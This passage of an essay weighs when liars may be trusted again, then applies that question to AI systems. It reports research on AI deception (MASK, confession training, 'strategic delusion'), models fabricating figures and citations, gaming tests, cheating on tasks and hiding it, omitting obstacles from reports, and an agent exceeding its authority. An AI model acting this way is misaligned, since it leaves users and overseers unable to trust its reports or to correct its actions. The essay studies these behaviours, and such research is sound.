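The same difficulty arises when enforcers lie to catch liars. An inspector might pose as a customer and invent an urgent order to see whether a supplier will give a false date. Like Korsgaard's philanthropist, he means well but does something underhand. Shiffrin argues that police officers should not lie in their investigations, because they also have to explain the law to citizens, who need to be able to believe them. In her view, anyone who punishes a liar with the wrong remedy also does wrong and falls into bad standing.

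The buyers can avoid the trap by enforcing the rule honestly. They can decline the supplier's offers, tell him why, and give other buyers an accurate account of what he did. This may catch fewer liars than undercover tests would, but it lets the buyers follow the rule themselves.

### What it takes to be readmitted

The supplier now says he is sorry and asks to trade again. For Kant, he never lost the right to truthful answers or to basic respect. He does need to recover his credibility, and an apology alone won't do that, since a man who has lied about five dates could be lying about his regret. In Schweitzer and colleagues' experiment, promises restored less trust when the partner had also deceived the participant.

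If, as Constant thought, a person loses his right to the truth because of what he would do with it, he regains that right when the danger passes, without having to feel remorse or wait for a set period. A would-be murderer who has given up the chase and wants to apologise would be entitled to know where his intended victim lives, although the householder would need good evidence before believing him. Cicero's pirate would presumably have to give up piracy to stop being everyone's enemy.

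Shiffrin asks the supplier to start being truthful, and asks the others to deal with him honestly enough to make that possible. A buyer who promised to review his case after a year without intending to would be lying to him about the thing that might lead him to reform. If she has already given him false deadlines, she too may have something to put right. Korsgaard, in *What's Wrong with Lying?*, observes that even people who lie for a good reason can feel guilty towards the person they deceived, and may want to apologise once the need for the lie has passed.

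A consequentialist would readmit a supplier who lied as soon as keeping him out did more harm than good. Time matters on this view only because it gives buyers more evidence and because a longer exclusion may deter other suppliers from lying. His remorse matters only if it makes another lie less likely. So buyers might have a reason to keep out even a supplier who had truly reformed.

Miller's account sets the highest standard, because it requires the supplier to change his reasons as well as his conduct. He may give accurate dates for a year only because he fears another ban, so buyers who insisted on proof of an honest character might never readmit anyone.

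They can ask for repair instead. The supplier could repay what the buyer spent on idle crews and show her his production schedule so she can check each new date against it. She would not have to believe he is sorry. If he did both and his dates proved accurate, her only remaining moral reason to refuse him over the old lies would be to deter other suppliers from lying.

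## When does a false statement by an AI system count as a lie?

The supplier may have an AI system handle his correspondence. If the system promises the buyer her steel by Friday and the steel arrives a week late, she doesn't yet know whether anyone lied to her. That depends partly on whether the system believed the date was false, and researchers disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs.

If she avoided the question by refusing to deal with any system that can produce false statements, she would have to refuse every system that can make statements, and every clerk who might replace it. A system that can write "the steel has left the mill" can also write "the steel has not left the mill", and one of the two is always false.

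### Four kinds of false statement

Suppose a clerk types the wrong date into the supplier's schedule, and the system repeats it from the schedule. This is an error, because the system would give anyone the same date and correcting the schedule would correct the answer.

If the buyer's order is missing from the schedule and the system still gives her the date "12 June", it has made a confident guess, which AI researchers call a hallucination. Many tests reward guessing. Suppose a system can correctly answer 60 of 100 test questions and guesses the other 40, getting 10 right. It scores 70, but would score only 60 if it answered "I don't know" to those 40. The software vendor CodingFleet describes an index by the company Artificial Analysis that penalises wrong answers but not "I don't know". If the test deducts a point for each wrong answer, the system scores 40 by guessing and 60 by answering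 "I don't know".

The buyer might also ask the system to play an evasive salesman so she can rehearse a negotiation. When it tells her the lorry left this morning, it doesn't mislead her, because she asked for the role and knows there is no lorry.

Finally, the system might tell the supplier's warehouse that the steel will be ready on the 20th but tell the buyer it will be ready on the 10th. This case most resembles a lie, because the system's answer to the buyer conflicts with what it represents as true elsewhere, and she has no reason to think it is playing a role.

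A single answer can mix these cases. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes a model that could not find some earnings figures for a California county, made them up and presented them as facts from a legitimate source. The figures might pass for guesses, but the claim about their source is harder to excuse because the model had searched for the figures and failed to find them.

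### Testing for belief and intention

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a definition of deception that can apply to AI systems because it depends only on how an agent behaves and would behave. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if

- S intentionally causes T's decision,
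- T believes φ, and φ is false, and
- S does not believe φ.

An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false. It intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. The test is whether it would be willing to switch policies if the outcome were guaranteed anyway.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a war game. A signaller is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It either defends or retreats. An opponent who wants to attack only weak signallers sees this choice and then decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 points if the opponent doesn't attack, and a separate 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. A weak signaller defends because the opponent then treats it as strong and doesn't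 attack, which earns it 2 points. If it retreated, the opponent would attack and it would get only 1.

The opponent falsely believes that the signaller is strong, because it acts as if it had seen a strong signaller and would have attacked if it had seen a weak one. If the opponent were certain to hold off, the weak signaller would retreat and get 3, so it must be defending to prevent the attack. Because the signaller defends whether it is strong or weak, it doesn't count as believing that it is strong. It has therefore deceived the opponent, although it made no statement and the opponent knows the odds. The signaller doesn't count as believing that it is weak either, even though it has observed this, because "belief" here means what an agent's behaviour responds to, which can differ from the information it has.

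This definition lets a developer check for deception without looking inside the system. Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that tests a policy in every possible situation, and used it during training to reject deceptive policies. In two small games, their agents learned the best honest policy. They also tried removing any incentive for the agent to influence the other player. This prevented deception too, but the agent learned nothing in a game where it could gain only by influencing the other player.

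Outside such games, the definition is hard to enforce. Sahbane and colleagues warn that checking every situation may be impossible in realistic problems. The buyer has only the messages she received, but to show that the supplier's system intended to win her order, she would need to know what it would have written if the order had been certain.

### Judging the statement instead

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes a standard that doesn't depend on beliefs or intentions. It defines an AI "lie" as a false statement that some process has strongly selected because it benefits the speaker, with little or no pressure towards truth. Suppose a developer rewards a sales system for completed orders, and it learns to write "in stock" whenever that closes a sale. Its false statements about stock are lies on this definition, even though nobody told it to lie and it may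 have no belief about the stock.

They want to enforce a broader standard, under which AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when a contemporary AI system could have recognised this. Repeating a wrong date from a haulier the system had good reason to trust would not be negligent, but making up a date probably would be. The buyer can check the schedule and compare the system with others without having to determine what it believed.

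Evans and colleagues give several reasons for not relying on honesty alone. A developer could escape an honesty test by building a system that nobody can interpret. And if a system gains by making a false statement but may state only what it believes, it has an incentive to acquire the false belief, which they call "strategic delusion". The supplier could exploit this loophole without technical skill by keeping two schedules, one accurate and one optimistic, and connecting the system only to the optimistic one. The system would then give the buyer false dates that it believed. Evans and colleagues compare such arrangements to a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats something that other staff know to be false. They would hold the supplier responsible for feeding his own system misleading information.

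A truthfulness standard also needs someone to decide what is true. Evans and colleagues worry that political interests could capture the institutions that do this, and that evaluators may understand a subject less well than the systems they judge.

The standard also permits misleading truths. Engadget describes an OpenAI agent that had correctly identified some large lakes but could not provide the citation the task required. It uploaded its answer to the internet and cited the upload. A reader would have taken the citation for independent support. Ward's definition could count this as deception, but a test for false statements could easily miss it. Evans and colleagues suggest asking a system follow-up questions, such as whether an independent auditor would find its answers misleading. This helps only if the system answers those questions truthfully.

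### How MASK separates honesty from accuracy

Many tests of "honesty" check whether a model's statements are true, so a model that knows more scores better even if it lies just as readily. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, compared models' statements with their own beliefs instead. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a fact that researchers can check, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The test works as follows:

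1. The researchers give the model a "pressure prompt", which describes a situation where a false statement would serve some purpose, and record its statement, S.
2. They ask about the same fact three times without the pressure. For yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. If the answers are consistent, they treat them as the model's belief, B. If not, they record that it has no belief.
3. Another language model reads the responses and extracts the value that each one commits to, if any.
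4. A program compares the values. If S differs from B, the model lied. If B differs from the truth, the model was inaccurate.

The true poverty rate was 11.4 per cent. A model that gives this figure in answer to a neutral question but writes 5 per cent in a press statement is dishonest, even though its belief is accurate. If a model gives 9 per cent both times, it is honest but mistaken. If it believes the rate is 9 per cent but writes 11.4 under pressure, the test counts the statement as a lie even though it is true, just as the supplier lied about a Friday delivery that happened to arrive on time.

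Ren and colleagues list lying rates for ten models, from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0 per cent for Grok 2. Their honesty score is 100 minus this rate, so evasive answers raise it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4, but no model was explicitly honest in more than 46 per cent of cases. Claude must therefore have evaded the question or shown no consistent belief in at least 27 per cent of cases.

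Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest under pressure (−0.60).

The researchers checked their method by labelling 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automated results 86.4 per cent of the time. They also removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied. When evasive answers were excluded, its replies agreed with the test in 83.6 per cent of cases.

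Ren and colleagues built an intention to mislead into MASK's prompts, so the benchmark doesn't test whether the model itself intends to mislead. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of prompt, which include requests to invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, and misreport to users facts that the model received privately. Ren and colleagues left out obvious role-play, but a model that writes a false press statement is still doing what someone asked. Unlike the buyer rehearsing her negotiation, the people who read the press statement don't know about the request. The scores therefore measure how readily models help to mislead people when pushed, but not how often they would do so otherwise.

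### Newer measurements

Anthropic's later models score much higher on MASK than the 73.4 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though the scores may not be comparable. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the company's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives honesty rates of 95.4 per cent for that model, 90.3 for Opus 4.6 and 89.1 for Sonnet 4.6. Mashable's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) gives 91.7 for Opus 4.7. But Anthropic was reporting on its own models, and two thirds of the MASK examples are public, so developers could train on them. The results also depend on the kind of honesty tested. Mythos Preview corrected false assumptions in users' questions only 80.0 per cent of the time.

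Other developers' models may not have improved as much. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that models tested with MASK's method still showed substantial dishonesty under pressure. Honesty varied widely even among models of similar size and accuracy, and stronger reasoning did not guarantee it.

A newer comparison by the security company Gray Swan appears under a headline about which AI models are the most honest. According to Dir.bg's *Изкуственият интелект се научи да мами*, GPT-6.2 Astra tried to game the scoring in 0.8 per cent of cases across 25 test scenarios, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Gaming a test is cheating, but it need not involve a false statement. A model that rarely games tests can also still mislead. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that these two models were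 more likely than GPT-6 Astra "to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". MASK would not count such omissions as lies.

Small changes in a test can also change how honest a model appears. Bronder (2026), in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, had a language model play a text adventure and declare whether its quest was complete, impossible or still undecided. Its verdicts could be checked against the game engine. Adding one sentence that explained what counted as success reduced false verdicts from 18 out of 59 to none out of 58. When Bronder repeated the same set-up, the mix of verdicts was unstable in three of four cases. This demonstration used a single system, but it suggests that one run of one test is not enough to call a model a habitual liar.

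### Training systems to confess

The buyer would need to check less if the supplier's system admitted its own misconduct. Training can discourage such admissions. If developers reward a model for work that looks good, the model may lose the reward by admitting that it took a shortcut.

OpenAI tried to remove this conflict in 2025 with a method it calls confessions. As *Split Personality Training* (2026) explains, the model writes a separate confession after its main answer, and the reward for honesty in the confession doesn't depend on how well it did the task. A supplier could similarly pay a clerk one bonus for sales and another for an accurate list of late orders, and never cut the sales bonus because of what the list shows. In OpenAI's tests, its models rarely failed to report misbehaviour.

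*Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes a simpler method. It turns 385 school-level questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, into 770 short conversations. In each one, the assistant gives one of the answers, the user asks whether it was true, and the assistant truthfully says yes or no. *Split Personality Training* reports that models trained this way also became more willing to admit hidden objectives, even under adversarial questioning, although the training examples covered only simple facts.

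A confession comes after the misconduct, so the buyer may already have paid her crew. She also has reason to doubt the confession, because it comes from the same system that misled her. During training, someone has to judge whether each confession is accurate, and if the judge misses the misconduct, the model can be rewarded for honesty when it denies it. *Split Personality Training* adds that teaching honesty to the model that does the work could make it worse at that work, so it trains the honest reporter as a separate component, which is switched off while the main model works.

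Tests of recent models give the buyer little reason to rely on confessions yet. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that all five leading models it had tested on cybersecurity tasks had cheated. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) says that most would not admit it when asked. But NDTV's *Leading AI Models Cheat But Don't See It As Wrongdoing* says that they often admitted cheating but did not acknowledge that it was wrong. It also quotes the institute as saying that models "did not reliably report this behaviour when asked". Two of the five, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, scored above 90 per cent on MASK, so a model can resist pressure to misstate facts and still break the rules of a task.

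### Who has the habit?

Even if an AI system's lies form a pattern, it isn't obvious which agent is the habitual liar. The supplier uses a model that many other firms also use. He gives it his own instructions, and a separate running copy may handle each conversation. The buyer's choice of culprit determines whom she shuts out:

| Who bears the record | What the buyer refuses | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
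| **The model** | every firm's system that runs on it | punishes firms that use it honestly |
| **One running copy** | one conversation | the next copy may do the same |
| **The model under the supplier's instructions** | the supplier's assistant | he can change the instructions overnight |
| **The supplier** | all his messages, whoever writes them | other firms may have the same trouble with the model |

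Even the term "the model" can be ambiguous. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned release in October 2026. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. But according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company will use the same base model for future versions of GPT-6. Banning only GPT-6.1 Astra would leave out those versions, but banning the base model would also exclude any version that further training had corrected. Products with different names can also share a model. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, these two Anthropic products are the same underlying model with different safeguards. If the buyer catches one of them lying, she has reason to doubt the other.

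Excluding a single copy achieves very little. A copy that disappears when the conversation ends has no future trade to lose, so the threat of exclusion can't deter it. Its lie is still evidence about other copies, though Bronder's unstable results suggest that she needs more than one lie to judge them. An assistant that kept its memory for months could build up its own record.

The supplier's instructions may explain much of the pattern. Ren and colleagues found that telling a model to be honest raised the honesty scores of two small models by 12.2 and 8.8 percentage points, although both still lied. A model that gives false dates for this supplier may give accurate ones for his rival. To predict whether the next date will be accurate, the buyer therefore needs the model's record under the same instructions, but she usually can't see the instructions or tell when they change.

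The supplier is easier to identify, and he can lose business. If he told the system to subtract ten days from every date, he is lying through it, as he could through a clerk. If the developer trained it to close sales and he didn't know, he hasn't lied, but he can replace it once she complains. Evans and colleagues would hold the developer or the supplier responsible, depending on who caused the falsehood.

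The buyer can sometimes find out whether the false dates came from the model or the supplier by asking the supplier to change models. If the dates become accurate, the old model was probably the source, and she should warn other firms that use it. If they are still ten days early, she should look at what the supplier tells his systems to say.

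## Do AI agents that lie also fail to cooperate?

Even if the buyer establishes that the false dates she received came from the supplier's AI model and not from his instructions, she still doesn't know whether an agent running on that model would cheat her over the steel. In three studies from 2026, researchers had language models play games in which an agent could announce one move and make another, then looked at who gained and lost.

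### Who gains from a broken announcement

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) reported tests of nine models from six developers, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games with three to five players. The researchers told it the rules and what it and the other players had announced, then asked what it would actually do. Each game lasted one round, so a model that broke its announcement risked no retaliation.

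The models broke their announcements in 56.6 per cent of scenarios on average, with rates ranging from 29.4 per cent for Qwen3-30B to 68.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

Shi and colleagues then sorted the breaches by their effects, assuming that the other players did what they had announced. Like Erat and Gneezy's types of white lie, the categories depend on who benefits, but here the agent's payoff is set against the welfare of the whole group:

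| Type of breach | Effect on the agent | Effect on the group | How often models committed it when they could |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Win-win** | gains | no worse off | 72.9% |
| **Selfish** | gains | worse off | 38.4% |
| **Altruistic** | does not gain | better off | 27.7% |
| **Sabotaging** | does not gain | no better off | 19.3% |

In one of their examples, the model plays one of three people fishing in a lake. Each can catch up to five fish, but if they catch more than nine between them, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything. The model has announced that it will catch two, and each of the others has announced four. If all three keep their word, they catch ten and ruin the lake, so the model can cooperate only by breaking its word. Catching one fish is a win-win breach, because the model saves the lake and still gets a fish. Catching none is an altruistic breach, because only the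 others benefit.

Two models can break their word equally often and still treat the group differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B both broke their word at an average rate of 56.6 per cent, but Claude committed selfish breaches in about 14 per cent of scenarios and Qwen in about 22 per cent.

The contrast is sharper in the Diner's Dilemma, a Prisoner's Dilemma for several players. Five diners agree to split a bill equally. A cheap dish costs $2 and is worth $5 to the person who eats it, while an expensive dish costs $8 and is worth $10. A diner who switches to the expensive dish gains $3.80 after paying her share of the extra cost, but each of the other four pays $1.20 more, so the table loses $1 overall. Each diner comes out $3 ahead if everyone orders the cheap dish, but only $2 ahead if everyone orders the expensive one.

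In the five-player version, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated far more than GPT-5, even though it broke slightly more of its announcements (60 per cent, compared with 50). All of GPT-5's breaches were selfish, while five of Llama's six were altruistic. It follows that GPT-5 ordered the expensive dish in all ten scenarios, while Llama ordered the cheap, cooperative one in nine.

The overall rate also partly reflects the test's design, which gave each model every possible announcement equally often. A model that ignored its announcements and always made the same choice would break half of them in a game with two options and five in six in a game with six. GPT-5 did break 83 per cent of its announcements in the Public Goods game, where players put zero to five tokens into a shared pool. A player that always gave all five tokens would have had the same rate as one that always gave none.

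### Did the models notice?

Shi and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to rate how far models acknowledged breaking their announcements in the reasoning that accompanied 20,428 such breaches. About 54 per cent of the reasoning samples either left out the announcement or mentioned it without acknowledging any departure from it. Another 30 per cent described the change in neutral terms, such as reconsidering. Only 16 per cent called the breach a lie or a broken promise, or discussed it as a strategy.

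The researchers conclude that most models broke their promises without acknowledging that they were doing so. Their scores support a weaker claim, because most breaches went unacknowledged for only four of the nine models. The unacknowledged share ranged from 21 per cent for Qwen3-235B to 89 per cent for GPT-5-nano. The prompt also asked for only brief reasoning, so a model may have considered its announcement without mentioning it.

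A larger problem for studying lying is that the models didn't choose their announcements. If a new clerk knows his office promised delivery on Friday but ships on Monday, he breaks the office's promise, but he hasn't lied to anyone. Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same choices, and they expect that models willing to break assigned promises would also break their own. They may be right, but an agent could also care less about a promise it never made. Each model was also instructed to maximise its own outcome, which pushed it towards breaking promises.

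### Two groups that broke nearly every announcement

In the July study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the models wrote their own announcements. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick played the same six games in groups of five, for ten rounds at a time. In every round, each agent first wrote a private plan. The agents then took turns making public announcements, and chose their moves after hearing them all. Afterwards, each agent rated its trust in every other agent from 1 to 5 and carried those ratings into the next round. The study covers about 126,000 agent-rounds (one agent playing one round).

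The private plans let the researchers distinguish a planned breach from a change of mind. An agent that plans to order the expensive dish but announces the cheap one has contradicted its own plan, which is much closer to a lie than anything in the April tests. In the games where agents broke their word most often, they had planned more than 90 per cent of the breaches in advance. GPT-5.2 behaved differently in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone loses unless somebody volunteers. It had planned only 4.5 per cent of its breaches there and usually changed course after hearing the others. Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect what produces a model's choice.

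In the Diner's Dilemma, groups of five GPT agents and groups of five Llama agents lied about equally often, breaking 96.7 and 98.4 per cent of their announcements respectively. But the GPT agents announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, so each earned $2.00 a round, the payoff for mutual defection. The Llama agents ordered the cheap dish after announcing the expensive one, and each earned $2.99, almost exactly the payoff for full cooperation.

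The Llama agents are real examples of the lying cooperator in the earlier four-agent comparison. They gave one another an average trust score of 1.07, close to the lowest possible, even though they cooperated in nearly every round.

Claude agents showed the reverse pattern. In the first round, they all announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. From the second round on, they mostly stopped lying, breaking between 6 and 28 per cent of their announcements, and their trust in one another rose from 1.00 to 2.92. But they still didn't cooperate, and kept ordering the expensive dish and earning about $2.00.

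Suppose a newcomer planned to order the cheap dish and could take the fifth seat at either table. If she chose by the trust scores, she would join the Claude agents. Assuming the other four ordered as usual, she would lose $1.80 there, but she would have gained $3 with the Llama agents.

### The same models in other games

The next table gives the percentage of announcements that agents broke when all five ran on the same model, with their average payoff per round in brackets:

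| Game | Why cooperation is difficult | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Diner's Dilemma** | everyone shares the cost of an expensive dish | 96.7% (2.00) | 26.7% (2.00) | 98.4% (2.99) |
| **El Farol Bar** | going out pays only if fewer than half go | 49.3% (−0.88) | 36.6% (0.71) | 98.6% (0.01) |
| **Tragedy of the Commons** | the lake collapses if the group catches too much | 74.2% (1.12) | 53.8% (1.15) | 10.2% (2.05) |
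| **Volunteer's Dilemma** | each player would rather someone else volunteered | 29.2% (−0.73) | 61.9% (−1.39) | 65.7% (−0.38) |
| **Public Goods** | players who give nothing still share the pool | 25.5% (5.15) | 19.8% (5.59) | 87.6% (5.38) |
| **Weakest Link** | the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 15.3% (0.62) | 0.0% (5.00) | 25.0% (2.44) |

Llama's rate ranged from 10.2 per cent in the fishing game to 98.6 per cent in the bar game. It was the least honest of the three models in every game except the fishing game, where it was the most honest by a wide margin, so a buyer who had seen only that game would have misjudged it.

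The results give some support to the idea that honest agents cooperate better. The most honest model earned the most in four of the six games. In Weakest Link, where players do best by matching one another's effort, the Claude agents always did what they had announced and earned the highest possible payoff in every round.

But Llama earned the most in two of the five games where it was the least honest, and came second in the other three. In the bar game, its agents nearly always said they would go out and then stayed at home. This harmed nobody, but the group averaged roughly zero, when it would have averaged 4 if two of the five agents had gone. With only three models, one unusual model can change the pattern, so these rankings are weak evidence in either direction.

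In the Public Goods game, GPT and Claude agents both broke nearly all of their announcements in the first round and fewer than one in ten in the last. The average payoff in this game is 5 plus half the average contribution, so we can calculate the average contribution from the payoffs. By the last round, the Claude agents were contributing about two of their five tokens each, while the GPT agents were openly contributing almost nothing.

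### Llama among strangers

Real agents will often deal with agents that run on other companies' models. When Shi and colleagues put one Llama agent at a table with four agents of another kind, and had it announce first, the Diner's Dilemma went badly for it:

| The other four agents | Llama earned | Each of the others earned | Share of the others' announcements that were deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
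| **GPT-5.2** | 0.82 | 2.37 | 79% |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 0.02 | 2.62 | 14% |

Llama did worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. It earned 0.23 with the GPT agents and lost 0.10 a round with the Claude agents.

Shi and colleagues think Llama behaves as if an announcement were a commitment, ordering the cheap dish when the others say they will, while GPT and Claude treat announcements as cheap talk. This explanation fits the GPT table, where most of the announcements were deceptive, better than the Claude table. The payoffs at the Claude table imply that the Claude agents ordered the expensive dish in almost every round. Their low rate of deception means that they usually said they would, yet Llama still ordered the cheap dish about half the time.

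So Llama lost more to four agents that mostly told the truth than to four that mostly lied. If it had refused to play with liars, it would have left the GPT group and stayed with the more truthful group, where it did worse.

Llama protected itself to some extent at the GPT table, where it ordered the cheap dish in only about 31 per cent of rounds, far less often than with other Llama agents. When two Llama agents sat with three GPT agents, the Llama agents did better, with 4.38 a round against 1.53. Shi and colleagues do not explain this reversal. They found much smaller gaps in most of the other games, and they warn against using their rates as estimates of how often deployed systems deceive.

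Trust scores misled agents in mixed groups too. When one GPT agent played with four Claude agents, their average trust in it rose from 2.76 in the first five rounds to 4.06 in the last five. The Claude agents had learned that the GPT agent's announcements were reliable, but all five agents earned $2.00 throughout, the payoff for mutual defection.

### Permission to lie

In the Diner's Dilemma, an agent can hurt the others only by raising their bill. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues studied a harsher game in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (June 2026), in which agents could attack and eliminate one another. Twenty agents, all running GPT-5-mini, built up industry and weapons for up to 40 turns. Polluting industry and weapons used up a shared biosphere, and if it ran out, everyone lost. The researchers deceived the agents by telling them that green industry could restore the biosphere,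 when it could only slow the damage.

Before each turn, agents could tell their neighbours whom they meant to attack, if anyone. In some runs the instructions added that they were allowed to lie. In some runs agents could also see how often each neighbour's past declarations had been true, which the researchers call reputation memory. The table gives the share of agents that survived, with the share of the biosphere left at the end in brackets:

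| | No permission to lie | Permission to lie |
|---|---|---|
| **No reputation memory** | 26% (40%) | 40% (46%) |
| **Reputation memory** | 32% (54%) | 47% (61%) |

Agents allowed to lie survived more often and used up less of their shared resources, but attacks rose from between 312 and 321 per run to about 345.

The kinds of lie the agents told may help explain how more lying could go with better results. Agents made false declarations 44 per cent of the time without permission to lie and 65 per cent of the time with it. Most of these were bluffs, in which an agent threatened an attack and didn't make it, or diversions, in which it named one target and hit another. Promises of peace followed by an attack made up only about 0.4 to 2 per cent of declarations, and permission to lie hardly changed that. A neighbour could usually rely on a promise of peace, even from an agent that often made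 false threats.

Bhandary and colleagues didn't record the agents' private plans, so some of the declarations they count as lies may be changes of mind. They also can't show that the lies themselves saved anyone, because a sentence permitting agents to lie might have changed their behaviour in other ways. The study came out of a five-day workshop and used one model, with every agent starting from the same position. It is best read as a counterexample, which other researchers still need to repeat, to the claim that more lying must mean less cooperation.

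Its other comparisons also make survival hard to interpret. On average, 65 per cent of agents survived in runs where they could not make declarations, compared with 35 per cent in runs where they could. But 40 per cent of the runs without declarations ended with the biosphere exhausted, compared with 7 per cent of the runs with them. Whether communication helped therefore depends on whether one cares more about preventing collapse or keeping individual agents alive.

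### Is there such a thing as a liar model?

A community could exclude certain models as liars only if a model's honesty in one setting carried over to others, and in these studies it often didn't. Qwen3-30B, the most faithful of the nine models in the April study, never broke an announcement in the Public Goods game but broke at least three quarters of them in the bar game. GPT-5-mini lied much more after researchers changed its instructions to permit lying. Claude Opus 4.6 was completely honest in one game but broke most of its announcements in another.

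The behaviour followed a pattern, though. In April, the average rate hardly changed between groups of three and groups of five. In July, the Llama agents broke between 95 and 100 per cent of their announcements in every round of the bar game. They were habitual liars in the sense used here, because anyone who had watched them could predict the next false announcement. The habit was specific to the model and the game, and it didn't show whether the model would cooperate.

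Suppose the buyer and four other firms share the cost of a freight container, and each leaves the booking of its own space to an AI agent. If she wants to know whether the supplier's agent will run up the shared bill, she should look at what it booked on earlier shipments. Its record on delivery dates comes from a different kind of dealing and could lead her to the wrong conclusion. She should also find out which models the other firms use, because an agent that shares costs fairly with copies of itself may act differently with other models.

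In all three studies, agents could lose money or be eliminated, but none could refuse to play with a partner it distrusted. So the studies can't show whether the threat of refusal would have made these agents more honest or more cooperative.

### A model that its developer held back

On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving an agent, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authority in internal tests. This problem was separate from the inaccurate accounts of its own work that Rai described.

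The reports describe agents that exceeded their authority and also misreported what they had done, so this isn't clearly a case of disqualification for lying alone. Exceeding its authority is a fault even if the agent admits it, because its user hasn't agreed to the action. Misreporting makes that fault harder to correct. Suppose an agent oversteps in 10 of 1,000 tasks. If it reports all ten, its supervisor can review those ten and undo the damage. If it conceals six, she has to check the other 996 tasks to find them. OpenAI therefore had a reason to worry about false reports that doesn't apply to the Llama agents, whose false announcements concealed only a cheap dinner.

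The refusal was also narrower than a ban, since OpenAI withheld one version from the public but kept the base model for later ones. A developer can be strict with one version because it can retrain the model and test it again. The buyer has no such option with her supplier, and she may lose his steel for good if she shuts him out.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, tends to leave out known obstacles when it reports on unfinished work, so a customer would still need to check those reports.

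## How can one cooperate with an agent whose word cannot be trusted?

A customer who can't rely on an agent's reports may still want its work, just as a court may need the evidence of a witness who has lied before. English and American courts once refused to hear many such witnesses, but later let them testify and took their records into account. Engineers and game theorists have found other ways to work with unreliable agents, some of which don't require anyone to decide whom to believe.

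### Witnesses with a record

Under the common law, people convicted of perjury, forgery and other serious crimes could not testify. According to Hansard, the record of debates in the British Parliament, the Attorney-General told the House of Commons in 1843 that a criminal in England could testify once he had served his sentence, unless his crime was perjury under a statute. A prisoner therefore could not give evidence on the last day of his sentence but could the next day. If the only witnesses to a murder in jail were prisoners, the Crown had to pardon one of them to get his evidence.

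One member of Parliament, Mr Darby, feared that the public would lose faith in the courts if criminals could testify, but Parliament abolished the rule against it. The Irish Statute Book's *Evidence Act, 1843* bars courts from excluding a witness for "incapacity from crime or interest". The preamble, reproduced in vLex's *Evidence Act 1843*, explains that such exclusions often obstructed the search for truth, and that the people deciding a case should judge for themselves how far to believe each witness.

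American federal courts took longer to settle the question. In *Rosen v. United States* (1918), the defendants were accused of conspiring to buy cheques stolen from letterboxes. Their co-defendant Broder pleaded guilty and testified for the government. He had already served a sentence for forgery, and the defendants argued that the law as it stood in 1789 therefore barred him from testifying. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that judges and juries are more likely to reach the truth if they hear everyone of competent understanding who seems to know the facts, and then decide how much weight each person's testimony deserves. Two justices dissented because they thought the court's earlier decisions still applied.

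In both countries, the exclusion of perjurers was the most persistent. The US Supreme Court explained that some jurisdictions kept it longer than other exclusions because perjury seemed to show more disregard for the truth than other crimes did. Congress removed the exclusion of perjurers from federal law in 1909.

A jury can learn from a witness it distrusts. Suppose the jurors think a defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. If the witness would accuse a guilty man nine times in ten and an innocent one six times in ten, his accusation raises the chance of guilt from 50 to 60 per cent. If he is equally likely to accuse either, his accusation changes nothing. Jurors who judge his reliability correctly lose nothing by listening, but those who don't know his record may overrate him. US federal rules therefore generally let the other side bring up a witness's convictions for crimes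 of dishonesty, though they restrict the use of convictions more than ten years old.

A court has a stronger reason for hearing a liar than a buyer has for trading with one. Broder may have known things that no honest witness knew, whereas the buyer can often get her steel elsewhere. The court could also test his story and didn't have to trust him with anything. But if the buyer needs information that only the supplier has, the courts' experience suggests that she should ask him for it and check what she can.

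### Reaching agreement among liars

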